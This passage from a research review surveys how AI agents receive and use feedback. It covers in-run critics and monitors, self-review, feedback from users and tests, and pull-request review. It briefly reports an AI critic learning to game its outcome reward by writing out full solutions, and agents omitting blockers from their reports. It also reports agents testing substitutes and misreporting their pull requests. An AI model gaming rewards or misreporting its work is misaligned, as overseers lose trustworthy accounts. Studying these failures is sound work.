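|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

Most of the gain came from training the critic, since an untrained critic based on the same model added less than two points on the supplied passages and lowered success on ALFWorld. With Wikipedia search, Caddie's lead over the much larger Kimi K3 is within the margin of error.

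Training the agent directly worked slightly better than giving it a critic, with a success rate of 49.7% on the supplied passages. When Polezhaev and colleagues combined the two methods by training a new critic for the trained agent, success rose to 63.6%.

Caddie also helped larger agents that were not used in its training. On the supplied passages, Kimi K3 improved from 38.6% to 51.0% with Caddie's advice. With an untrained copy of itself as the critic, its score fell to 30.2%, so a capable model does not necessarily give useful advice.

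#### One step earlier or later

Polezhaev and colleagues also delivered one critique at a fixed step, using two versions of Caddie. They trained version A with one continuation per critique and version B with five. These are the success rates on MuSiQue with supplied passages:

| Agent | Version | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | A | 22.1% | 17.8% | 30.9% | 33.7% |
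| Qwen3-30B | A | 36.4% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | B | 23.1% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | B | 34.4% | 25.2% | 35.9% | 34.8% |

Moving the advice from step 3 to step 4 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 17.75% to 30.88%. Step 3 was the worst time to give advice in every row, and Qwen3-4B did worse with advice at that step than with no advice.

Polezhaev and colleagues could not explain all of these differences from the runs. One cause may be a rule, used in the main experiments, that the agent must search at least three times before it answers. If the rule also applied here, step 3 may have been the agent's first chance to answer, and advice to look further would have reached it just as it was about to answer. The groups also differ because a run that ends before the chosen step receives no advice.

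In the customer-service tasks in τ³ Airline, the problem was instead that feedback could come too late. A critique at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent could already have committed to it. Polezhaev and colleagues observed this by reading individual runs and did not count how often it happened. Still, it shows why no fixed step suits every task. A question-answering agent may need several searches before there is much to criticize, but an agent that edits bookings can go wrong as soon as it looks up a customer.

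#### When the advice is wrong

In one retail task, a customer wanted the refund for a damaged bicycle on the card used for the order, a Mastercard ending in 8484. The agent had found the right card, but an untrained critic advised it to refund a Visa card ending in 6791. The agent followed this specific but incorrect advice, and the system rejected the return, which ruined the run.

Bad advice can also stop an agent from submitting an answer it has already found. In a web-research task, an agent had found the correct title of a paper when an untrained critic asked it to verify an author's university. The agent used up its remaining steps trying to do so and never gave a valid title. Given the same evidence, Caddie told the agent to answer.

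The most useful advice also depended on the agent. On DeepDive, the benchmark this task came from, Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and benefited most from suggestions to search again. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching and benefited most from being told to answer. This comparison is only descriptive, because each agent chose when to ask for advice.

On tasks that need no outside information, training a critic on final results can teach it to take over the task. In experiments with mathematics problems, the critic increasingly wrote out complete solutions for the agent to follow. The reward encourages this because a critique earns 1 every time if the agent reliably copies a correct solution from it, while a hint that leaves the agent some chance of failing earns less on average.

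### Correcting coding agents as they work

A process reward model evaluates the steps of a run while the run is in progress. *When Agents Go Astray* (2025) applied this idea to coding agents with a system called SWE-PRM. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe SWE-PRM as a model that checks a run against a list of common inefficiencies, such as redundant exploration, repeated tool calls and failure to stop.

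Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, built on that list. Every 5 or 10 steps, their critic checks the run for 12 kinds of error. For each error it finds, it gives the evidence and a sentence or two of general guidance, without commands or code. They trained the critic first to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, and then to prefer its own critiques that Opus had judged correct and clear.

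Six agents attempted SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With the better of two trained critics, each agent's solve rate rose by between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points. The table gives the results for the smaller critic.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Runs submitted: no critic → trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 75% → 69% |
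| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 93% → 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 58% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 36% → 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95% → 99% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 99% → 100% |

Some of these gains may come from getting agents to submit their work. After step 100 of the allowed 150, the critic's messages include the number of steps left and advice to submit soon. Without the critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted work in only 36% of its runs, so a reminder alone might have helped it a lot. Reminders can't explain the results for GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini, which nearly always submitted without the critic, yet their solve rates rose by 14.4 and 9.2 points with it.

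The untrained critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points. A larger untrained critic that Gandhi and colleagues examined gave nearly the same advice every time. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and it advised running the test script. The advice interrupted agents even on tasks they would have solved alone. After training, the critics gave more useful directions. In one run, an agent's editing command inserted another copy of the same method each time it ran. The trained critic pointed out the repetition and suggested a different way to edit the file, and the agent solved the task.

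General guidance worked slightly better than detailed instructions for training the small critics, but detailed critiques worked better when Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic. With those, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 26.8% with general guidance from Opus. Gandhi and colleagues found that the agent was copying from the detailed critiques. More than 30% of the lines in the submitted patch came straight from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks, compared with 1 of 50 with general guidance. This is good for someone who only needs the bug fixed, but much of the gain comes from a stronger model writing part of the patch. When Opus listed several possible fixes without choosing one, the agent picked the wrong fix and submitted it confidently.

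#### Wink at Meta

Nanda and colleagues tested their system, Wink, on the coding assistant that Meta's developers use. Their classifiers found misbehavior in about 29% of nearly 43,000 recorded runs. The most common kinds were departures from the user's instructions and repeated failures to call a tool correctly.

Wink checks the run at fixed intervals, for example every five steps, while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, it adds guidance to the agent's context as soon as the check finishes. The user doesn't see this guidance. Checking in parallel avoids delays, but the guidance can arrive too late. In some cases, the agent had already corrected itself.

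The agent recovered 90.9% of the time in runs with a single intervention and 79.1% of the time in runs with several. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because "recovered" means only that the agent made progress and did not repeat the misbehavior in the next 15 steps, not that it completed the task. A language model judged whether the agent had recovered, and a manual check found that about one in seven of its "recovered" labels was wrong. The figures also include agents that would have corrected themselves without help.

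Two comparisons with a control group give a better idea of Wink's effect. Wink found misbehavior in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also sent guidance. In a separate 15-day trial, half of the traffic had Wink. With Wink, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, token use per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These improvements are real but small. The trial's reported results do not cover whether the finished code was any better.

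The lower recovery rate after several interventions does not show that repeated advice does harm. A run may receive a second message because it is long and difficult, or because the first message failed. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs that did not recover and found that the most common reason was that the agent had ignored the guidance (37% of the sample).

### Advice the agent can use

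Feedback that names the fault helps the agent avoid changing things that are already right. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests this with agents that tend to invent details in tool calls when a user's request is ambiguous. A critic blocks suspicious calls and gives feedback that is either generic or specific to the faulty part. Specific feedback raised the success rate to 22.1% and cut the share of false blocks by more than two-thirds, to 2.9%. But on unfamiliar tasks, success stayed near 2% with every method, because the agent could not complete the work even when the critic identified the fault.

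An agent can also use feedback more easily when the fault leaves a trace it can check. Across nine benchmarks and four models, *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) found that feedback mainly repairs failures that leave a visible signal, such as a failed test or a rejected tool call. A table with the wrong quarters leaves no such signal, so a critic would have to supply the missing fact.

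Correcting a single action can be enough to turn a failed run into a success. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer, choosing tasks on which the agents failed repeatedly. They told a model that each run had failed and had it read the run and replace one action. The agent then continued from there five times. To remove the effect of trying again, they also had the agent continue five times from its original action and subtracted that success rate. The best of 13 models raised success by 51.3 points, although the differences between the models were not statistically significant. When a strong model had to change the last step instead of choosing one freely, its score fell by 17.1 points.

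Giving good advice is harder when the critic does not know how the run will end. In a second test, Canale and Soulis let supervisors watch runs, some of them successful, and replace one action just before it did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures in hindsight but the weakest of the five supervisors in this live test. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight. A critic's skill at explaining past failures is therefore a poor guide to whether it should interrupt an agent.

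Some runs also can't be saved. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting to save further cost. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. A warning system that only measures risk can't distinguish states where help is useful from states where it is wasted.

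Advice may help more before a run visibly goes wrong than at the point where it does. Li and colleagues inserted messages after every step of recorded runs and found that the messages usually helped most in the middle, while the first error a judge identified was usually in the last third. Advice also helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right, perhaps because the agent had by then already built on an earlier choice. They therefore train a monitor on the measured effects of advice instead of on the location of errors.

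Their results also fit the rule about failure rates, and they come from newer agents and more detailed messages than bare warnings. On ALFWorld, their Qwen agent succeeded in 52.5% of runs on its own, and sending one message in every run raised that to 69.0%. On AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, it succeeded in 65.5% of runs on its own, and the same policy lowered that by 9.9 points.

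## Feedback after the work is finished

After an agent finishes, it can review its own work, or someone else or a test can reveal a mistake. Self-review works best when the model can check its answers against clear rules. Feedback from people and tests usually improves the work, but agents often fix only part of the problem or break something else.

### Reviewing an answer without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to reconsider their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The models often failed to improve. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their methods relied on the correct answers, for instance to decide when the model should stop revising.

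Newer models do somewhat better, depending on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, then reread and revise their answers. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro on three benchmarks. In SAT, the model has to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level questions, here multiple choice.

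| Task | Model | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| BBEH, open-ended | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| BBEH, open-ended | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
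| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On SAT problems, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, the models almost never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and lost more than a quarter of its initially right answers. Claude Haiku lost about three quarters of its right answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 11%, so it was probably guessing, and the review may only have replaced one guess with another.

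Within BBEH, models gained more on tasks whose answers were easier to check. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less from a separate review because they have less to correct, or because they already check their work while reasoning. A model can also revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

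An agent that has written a quarterly report could usefully check whether the four quarters add up to the annual total. But this check wouldn't reveal that it had used calendar quarters instead of fiscal quarters, because both add up to an annual total.

### When the feedback comes from a model that knows the answer

A reviewer who knows what is wrong should be able to help more. To see how far such help can go, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, set up a loop with two models:

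1. The solver answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a feedback generator reads it alongside the correct answer and, where one exists, the full solution. It explains the error without revealing the answer.
3. The solver tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context.
4. The loop continues until the solver succeeds or has received ten rounds of feedback.

In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then 2 more. The solver correctly calculates that he has 35 left after the first loss, but then subtracts the 2 from 58. The feedback is to subtract them from 35 instead.

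The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning. Their accuracy rose quickly for the first two to four rounds and then more slowly. For each task, Jiang and colleagues calculated a ceiling, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 points below the ceiling on the AIME competition problems and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

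Detailed feedback still helped a lot. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations of its errors, compared with 46.6% when told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. On multiple-choice tasks, the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two options, although a model that never repeated a rejected option would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt.

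To find out whether poor feedback was to blame, Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Human reviewers agreed with its classification in 96% of the cases they checked.

| Task | Solver | Resisted good feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, extended reasoning | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
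| TriviaQA (trivia) | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, extended reasoning | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7, extended reasoning | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME | Both | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of these percentages probably rest on very few problems. For example, the 85.7% and 14.3% on GPQA match a six-to-one split of seven problems.

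"Resisted" is also misleading for some of the failures. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. A model that accepts the correction but can't do the arithmetic would count as resisting it.

Jiang and colleagues found that resistance to feedback had little connection to how many reasoning steps a problem needs or how familiar its subject is. Different models also tended to get stuck on different questions. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Jiang and colleagues also ruled out overconfidence, but the published version reports that models improve less on questions where they are more confident.

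When asked, the solvers said more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, including when they went on to repeat the error. An agent's claim to understand feedback is therefore poor evidence that it will fix its work. The experimenters had more success when they sampled 25 new answers and discarded any that the solver had already tried, which raised accuracy but still left it below the ceiling.

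The experiment could not measure any harm from feedback, because the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right. In practice, a reviewer may not know which answers are wrong and may criticize some that are right.

### Complaints from real users

The results look better in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). The researchers took 1,000 responses that users had complained about in real chats and had models revise each one, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

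These figures don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, because the experiments measured different things.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Problems with a known answer | Open-ended requests in chats |
| Source of feedback | A model that has seen the answer | The user |
| Revisions | Up to ten | One |
| Comparison | Full use of the feedback | Revision without the feedback |
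| Test of success | Match with the known answer | A model judges whether the revision addresses the complaint |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure how much feedback helps, while Jiang and colleagues also measure how much of its potential goes unused. In both experiments, feedback helped a lot but left some problems unsolved.

The test of success in the chats was also less reliable. Agreement between the judge and human reviewers was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.81 in a second experiment, where a model planted errors in good answers. For example, the model changed a command to delete inactive users from a database into a command to delete all users. In that experiment, feedback raised the large model's resolution rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

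The small model's reported gain of 35 points is probably too high. In 574 of the paper's 2,000 cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the error, which would allow a gain of at most 29 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed about half of the complaints because they would not apply to other users with the same request. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and says afterwards that it should be vegan. Since they excluded late clarifications like this one, their results mostly concern critiques of faulty answers rather than requirements the user forgot to mention.

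### When a test shows the failure

In the experiments so far, a model rewrites a single answer, whereas a coding agent has to change a whole project without breaking the parts that work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FeatureLoop, a set of 61 such tasks. In one, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw asks for connectors that reroute themselves when someone drags a shape. Automatic checks run after the agent finishes its work. If a check fails, the agent receives a report of the problem, for example that a connector stays in its old position.

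Twelve models attempted every task in three ways: with all the requirements given at once, with the requirements given in stages, and in stages with up to two failure reports at each stage. A run succeeded if the final software met every requirement and everything that worked at the start still worked.

| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
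| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

In FeatureLoop, models did better when they received the requirements in stages. The later requests add to the earlier ones and never overturn them, so the agent has little work to discard. Each new request also gives it another full turn to work on a smaller problem. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that missing information is most useful early.

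Failure reports raised the average success rate by a further 12.5 points but seldom led to a complete repair. When a stage failed, agents got everything working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. When agents repaired the requirement they were working on, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Agents also broke 11.4% of the requirements they had already met. Final success could still rise because agents can fix old faults at later stages, and the final check covers only the finished software.

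A model that is good at repairs can still break other parts of the project. Grok 4.6 repaired the largest share of failed stages but also broke the largest share of working requirements. Failure reports also increased token use by an average of 47.2%.

Results were more favorable in a study that awarded partial credit. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), agents built applications in three rounds and received a list of unmet requirements after each of the first two. Scores rose in 82.0% of round-to-round transitions, and 94.7% of runs ended with a higher score than after round one. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra time, since many of one model's first rounds reached the 90-minute limit with work unfinished.

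Repairs caused damage here too. In the third round, one team building a messaging application fixed profile editing but broke other features, including user search and message sending, and its score fell from 80.9 to 66.0. After a late correction, it is worth retesting the whole product, not just the part that failed.

### Review of agents' pull requests

Developers give agents late feedback every day through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. Other people and automated reviewers can comment on it and ask for revisions before someone merges it into the project or closes it without merging.

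In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests from coding agents and recorded who made changes in response to review.

| Agent | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer changed the code | No visible revision after review | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 49 |
| Devin | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 | 107 |
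| OpenAI Codex | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 | 167 |
| Cursor | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 33 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 28 (7.7%) | 28 (7.7%) | 288 (79.1%) | 20 (5.5%) | 364 |

When review led to visible changes, the agent made them alone in half the cases, and a reviewer stepped in for the other half. These figures leave out rejected pull requests, so they don't show what share of comments agents act on. An agent that ignored every comment would probably have most of its pull requests rejected.

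Projects also differ in how they use agents. The near absence of revisions for Codex may mean that its users corrected the work before opening the pull request. Estimates also differ widely on how much revision agents' work needs. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests needed additional changes.

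Rejection does not always mean that the agent's work was bad. Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

#### How agents respond to comments

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) mainly examined whether AI reviewers find the same problems in code as people do. They turned human reviewers' comments into tests, gave an AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent, and ran the tests on the agent's revised code. Between them, the AI reviewers' comments led to a passing revision in only about 40% of the tasks.

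In one case, a developer had limited each entry in a list to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without a limit. Claude Code, as the AI reviewer, noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400, and the coding agent's revision failed the test. A reviewer can therefore suggest a poor solution even after identifying the problem correctly. However, the test was strict because it checked for the specific field type the human had asked for.

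Outside the laboratory, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agents' code than on code written by people, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), commands that steer an agent make up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests.

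Zhong and colleagues also report that projects adopted 56.5% of suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. These figures mostly reflect how people, rather than agents, respond to feedback, because about 95% of the human reviewers' conversations and over 99% of the AI reviewers' were about code written by people.

More discussion does not seem to make a merge more likely. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), rejected pull requests had slightly more comments and revisions than merged ones, though neither number significantly predicted the outcome. Difficult changes probably attract more comments and are rejected more often, so this difference is not evidence that the comments did harm. Each additional failed automatic check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

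*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged pull requests from agents were merged less than six minutes after creation, which leaves almost no time for review. Merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found them more willing to review an agent's pull request if it was limited in scope, came with evidence of testing and had a responsive person behind it.

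#### Faults found after the merge

People discover some faults only after a change has been merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that later pull requests repaired 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. About half of the fixes came within a week.

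The same agent opened 69.6% of the pull requests that repaired agents' work. Here "the same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, so the repair may have come from a new run that had none of the original work in its context. A person may also have found the fault and asked for the repair. The percentage may be too high, because the search covered only a curated collection of pull requests, with about 5,000 merged ones from people, and would miss any repairs that people made outside it.

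Takerngsaksiri et al. and Peralta et al. used the same collection of pull requests, which ends in July 2025, so current agents may respond to review differently.

### What the agent leaves out of its report

A reviewer often starts with the agent's account of what it did. If the account omits a problem, the reviewer may not know where to look. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests, these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

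An honest report can also mislead if the agent tested the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of all failed FeatureLoop runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute, such as an internal function. An agent might truthfully report that its new merging function passes its test, while the live service still uses the old one. Similarly, an agent working on the quarterly report might test the formula for fiscal quarters but leave the old figures in the table.

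*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found clear mismatches between the description and the code in only 406 of about 23,000 pull requests. Projects accepted 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Reviewers may have rejected the changes because of the mismatch, or the agents may have written inaccurate descriptions mostly when the work had gone badly.

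A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence along with the summary. For the quarterly report, the evidence could be the date range used for each column and a list of anything the agent could not open or calculate.

### What late review can still change

A reviewer can reject finished work, ask for a repair, have the agent start again or choose between several versions. Starting again may work better if the agent can't see the failed attempt. Jiang and colleagues always kept earlier attempts in the context, and their solvers often returned to the same wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether removing those attempts would help.

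Choosing between versions requires a good judge, as the best-of-two results also suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a strong model compare the revisions made with and without the user's complaint. In the real chats where only the revision with the complaint had resolved the issue, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures depend on the unreliable test of success described above. But even on the planted errors, where that test was much more reliable, the judge chose the large model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. The judge did not see the complaint. If a user has already identified a fault, it makes sense to include that fault in the judge's instructions.

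Late feedback still can't undo an email the agent has sent. It suits pull requests because the project stays unchanged until someone merges the work, and other tasks can be set up the same way. If the harness saves the email to the board as a draft instead of sending it, the user can still discover after the agent has finished that it used the wrong calendar, and will only need to have the table redone.

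## Why agents defend, repeat or too readily abandon what they have done

Late feedback can fail because an agent keeps faulty work or because it discards correct work. Researchers have tested possible causes by changing one factor at a time. They have found good evidence that small models copy text from their context and that models favor their own earlier answers, but much weaker evidence that agents persist because of effort already spent. Most of these experiments use short questions instead of long runs, so it is uncertain how much each cause matters in an agent's work.

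### Copying a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the context. The error message should make the agent less likely to try the same call again. But language models also tend to repeat text from their context, and the failed call is now part of it. *Feedback That Backfires* compares the two effects by measuring the corrective gain:

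$$G = \ln p(a \mid C) - \ln p(a \mid C \oplus (a, e))$$

Here $a$ is the failed call, $C$ is the context before it, $e$ is the error message, and $p$ is the probability that the model writes the call next. The record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call if the gain is positive, and more likely if it is negative.

The experiment also uses a context in which the call receives only a neutral reply, $n$, such as "Call recorded." This splits the change into the effect of the call's text (its surface form) and the effect of the error message (its meaning):

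$$-G = \underbrace{\ln \frac{p(a \mid C \oplus (a, n))}{p(a \mid C)}}_{\text{surface form}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{p(a \mid C \oplus (a, e))}{p(a \mid C \oplus (a, n))}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

Suppose the probability of a call is 10% before the model tries it, 35% after the neutral reply and 40% after the error message. The gain is $\ln 0.10 - \ln 0.40$, or −1.39. The text of the call accounts for −1.25 of this, about 90%. The error message accounts for the rest and makes repetition slightly more likely.

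The experiment covered six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, working in a simulated office with 12 tools. The gain was negative for all six. When the models chose between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

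Rewording the error message made almost no difference to how likely the agent was to repeat a failed call, even when the message included a hint about the right argument. Telling it not to repeat failed calls made no difference either. Quoting the call in the error message made repetition more likely. So did each further failure of the same call, which is a reason to step in soon after an agent gets stuck.

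Removing the text of the call worked much better. When the harness replaced it with a short description of the failure, most of the effect disappeared. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text.

One of the models, with half a billion parameters, then worked freely on 24 tasks.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
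|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keeps everything but blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses a description and blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most probable next word, so restoring the old context led it to write the same call again. A model that picks its words partly at random would vary more, so this result is weak evidence about rollback in ordinary agents.

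Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run, the agent sent the same invalid command for writing a file five times. With exact repeats blocked, it kept the faulty command and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. With the instruction not to repeat calls, the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10, but that difference could be chance.

These results may not carry over to the much larger models that most agents use. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so the fit can't be used to predict where the effect ends. Larger agents do get stuck in loops, as the coding agent did when it kept inserting the same method into a file, but copying may not be the cause.

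### Preferring its own answer

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because models treat the same text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with questions such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The procedure had three steps:

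1. The model chooses an answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each option as its confidence.
2. In a new prompt, the model receives the question again along with advice from another model, which agrees, disagrees or gives no answer. The prompt states how accurate the adviser is, from 50% to 100%. The adviser does not exist.
3. The model gives its final answer.

The new prompt showed the model's first answer in half of the trials and "xx" in the other half. The model has no memory of the first prompt, so the "xx" hides the answer completely, which would be impossible with a human participant.

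The following table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its answer in three versions of the experiment.

| Version | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with the latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, with the first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to stick to an answer the model can see it chose a choice-supportive bias. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information, since it had produced that answer from the same question. Yet without advice, it never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence in that answer rose.

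The bias disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, although the answer was just as easy to copy. In another test, the model had to pick which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its original answer only 8.8% of the time, so its response still depended on the question.

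The same model also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63,$$

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would bring it down to about 0.36, and the model would switch. It even tended to follow advisers with 50% accuracy, who are no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was above about 77%. When the adviser agreed with it, its confidence rose by roughly the right amount.

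These two errors partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its first answer 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Its final confidence in its first answer was far too low when the answer was hidden and slightly too high when it was visible. This could help explain why an agent sometimes seems stubborn and at other times gives in immediately.

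GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible. If the bias extends to longer work, a new agent that is given a draft as someone else's work might judge a critique of it more fairly than the agent that wrote it. But these figures measure how often answers changed, not whether they improved, and an agent without this bias might also abandon the parts of the draft that were right.

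### Escalation of commitment

People often keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call it the sunk-cost fallacy. If agents behaved this way, they would resist feedback more as a run went on, even when changing course would still take little work.

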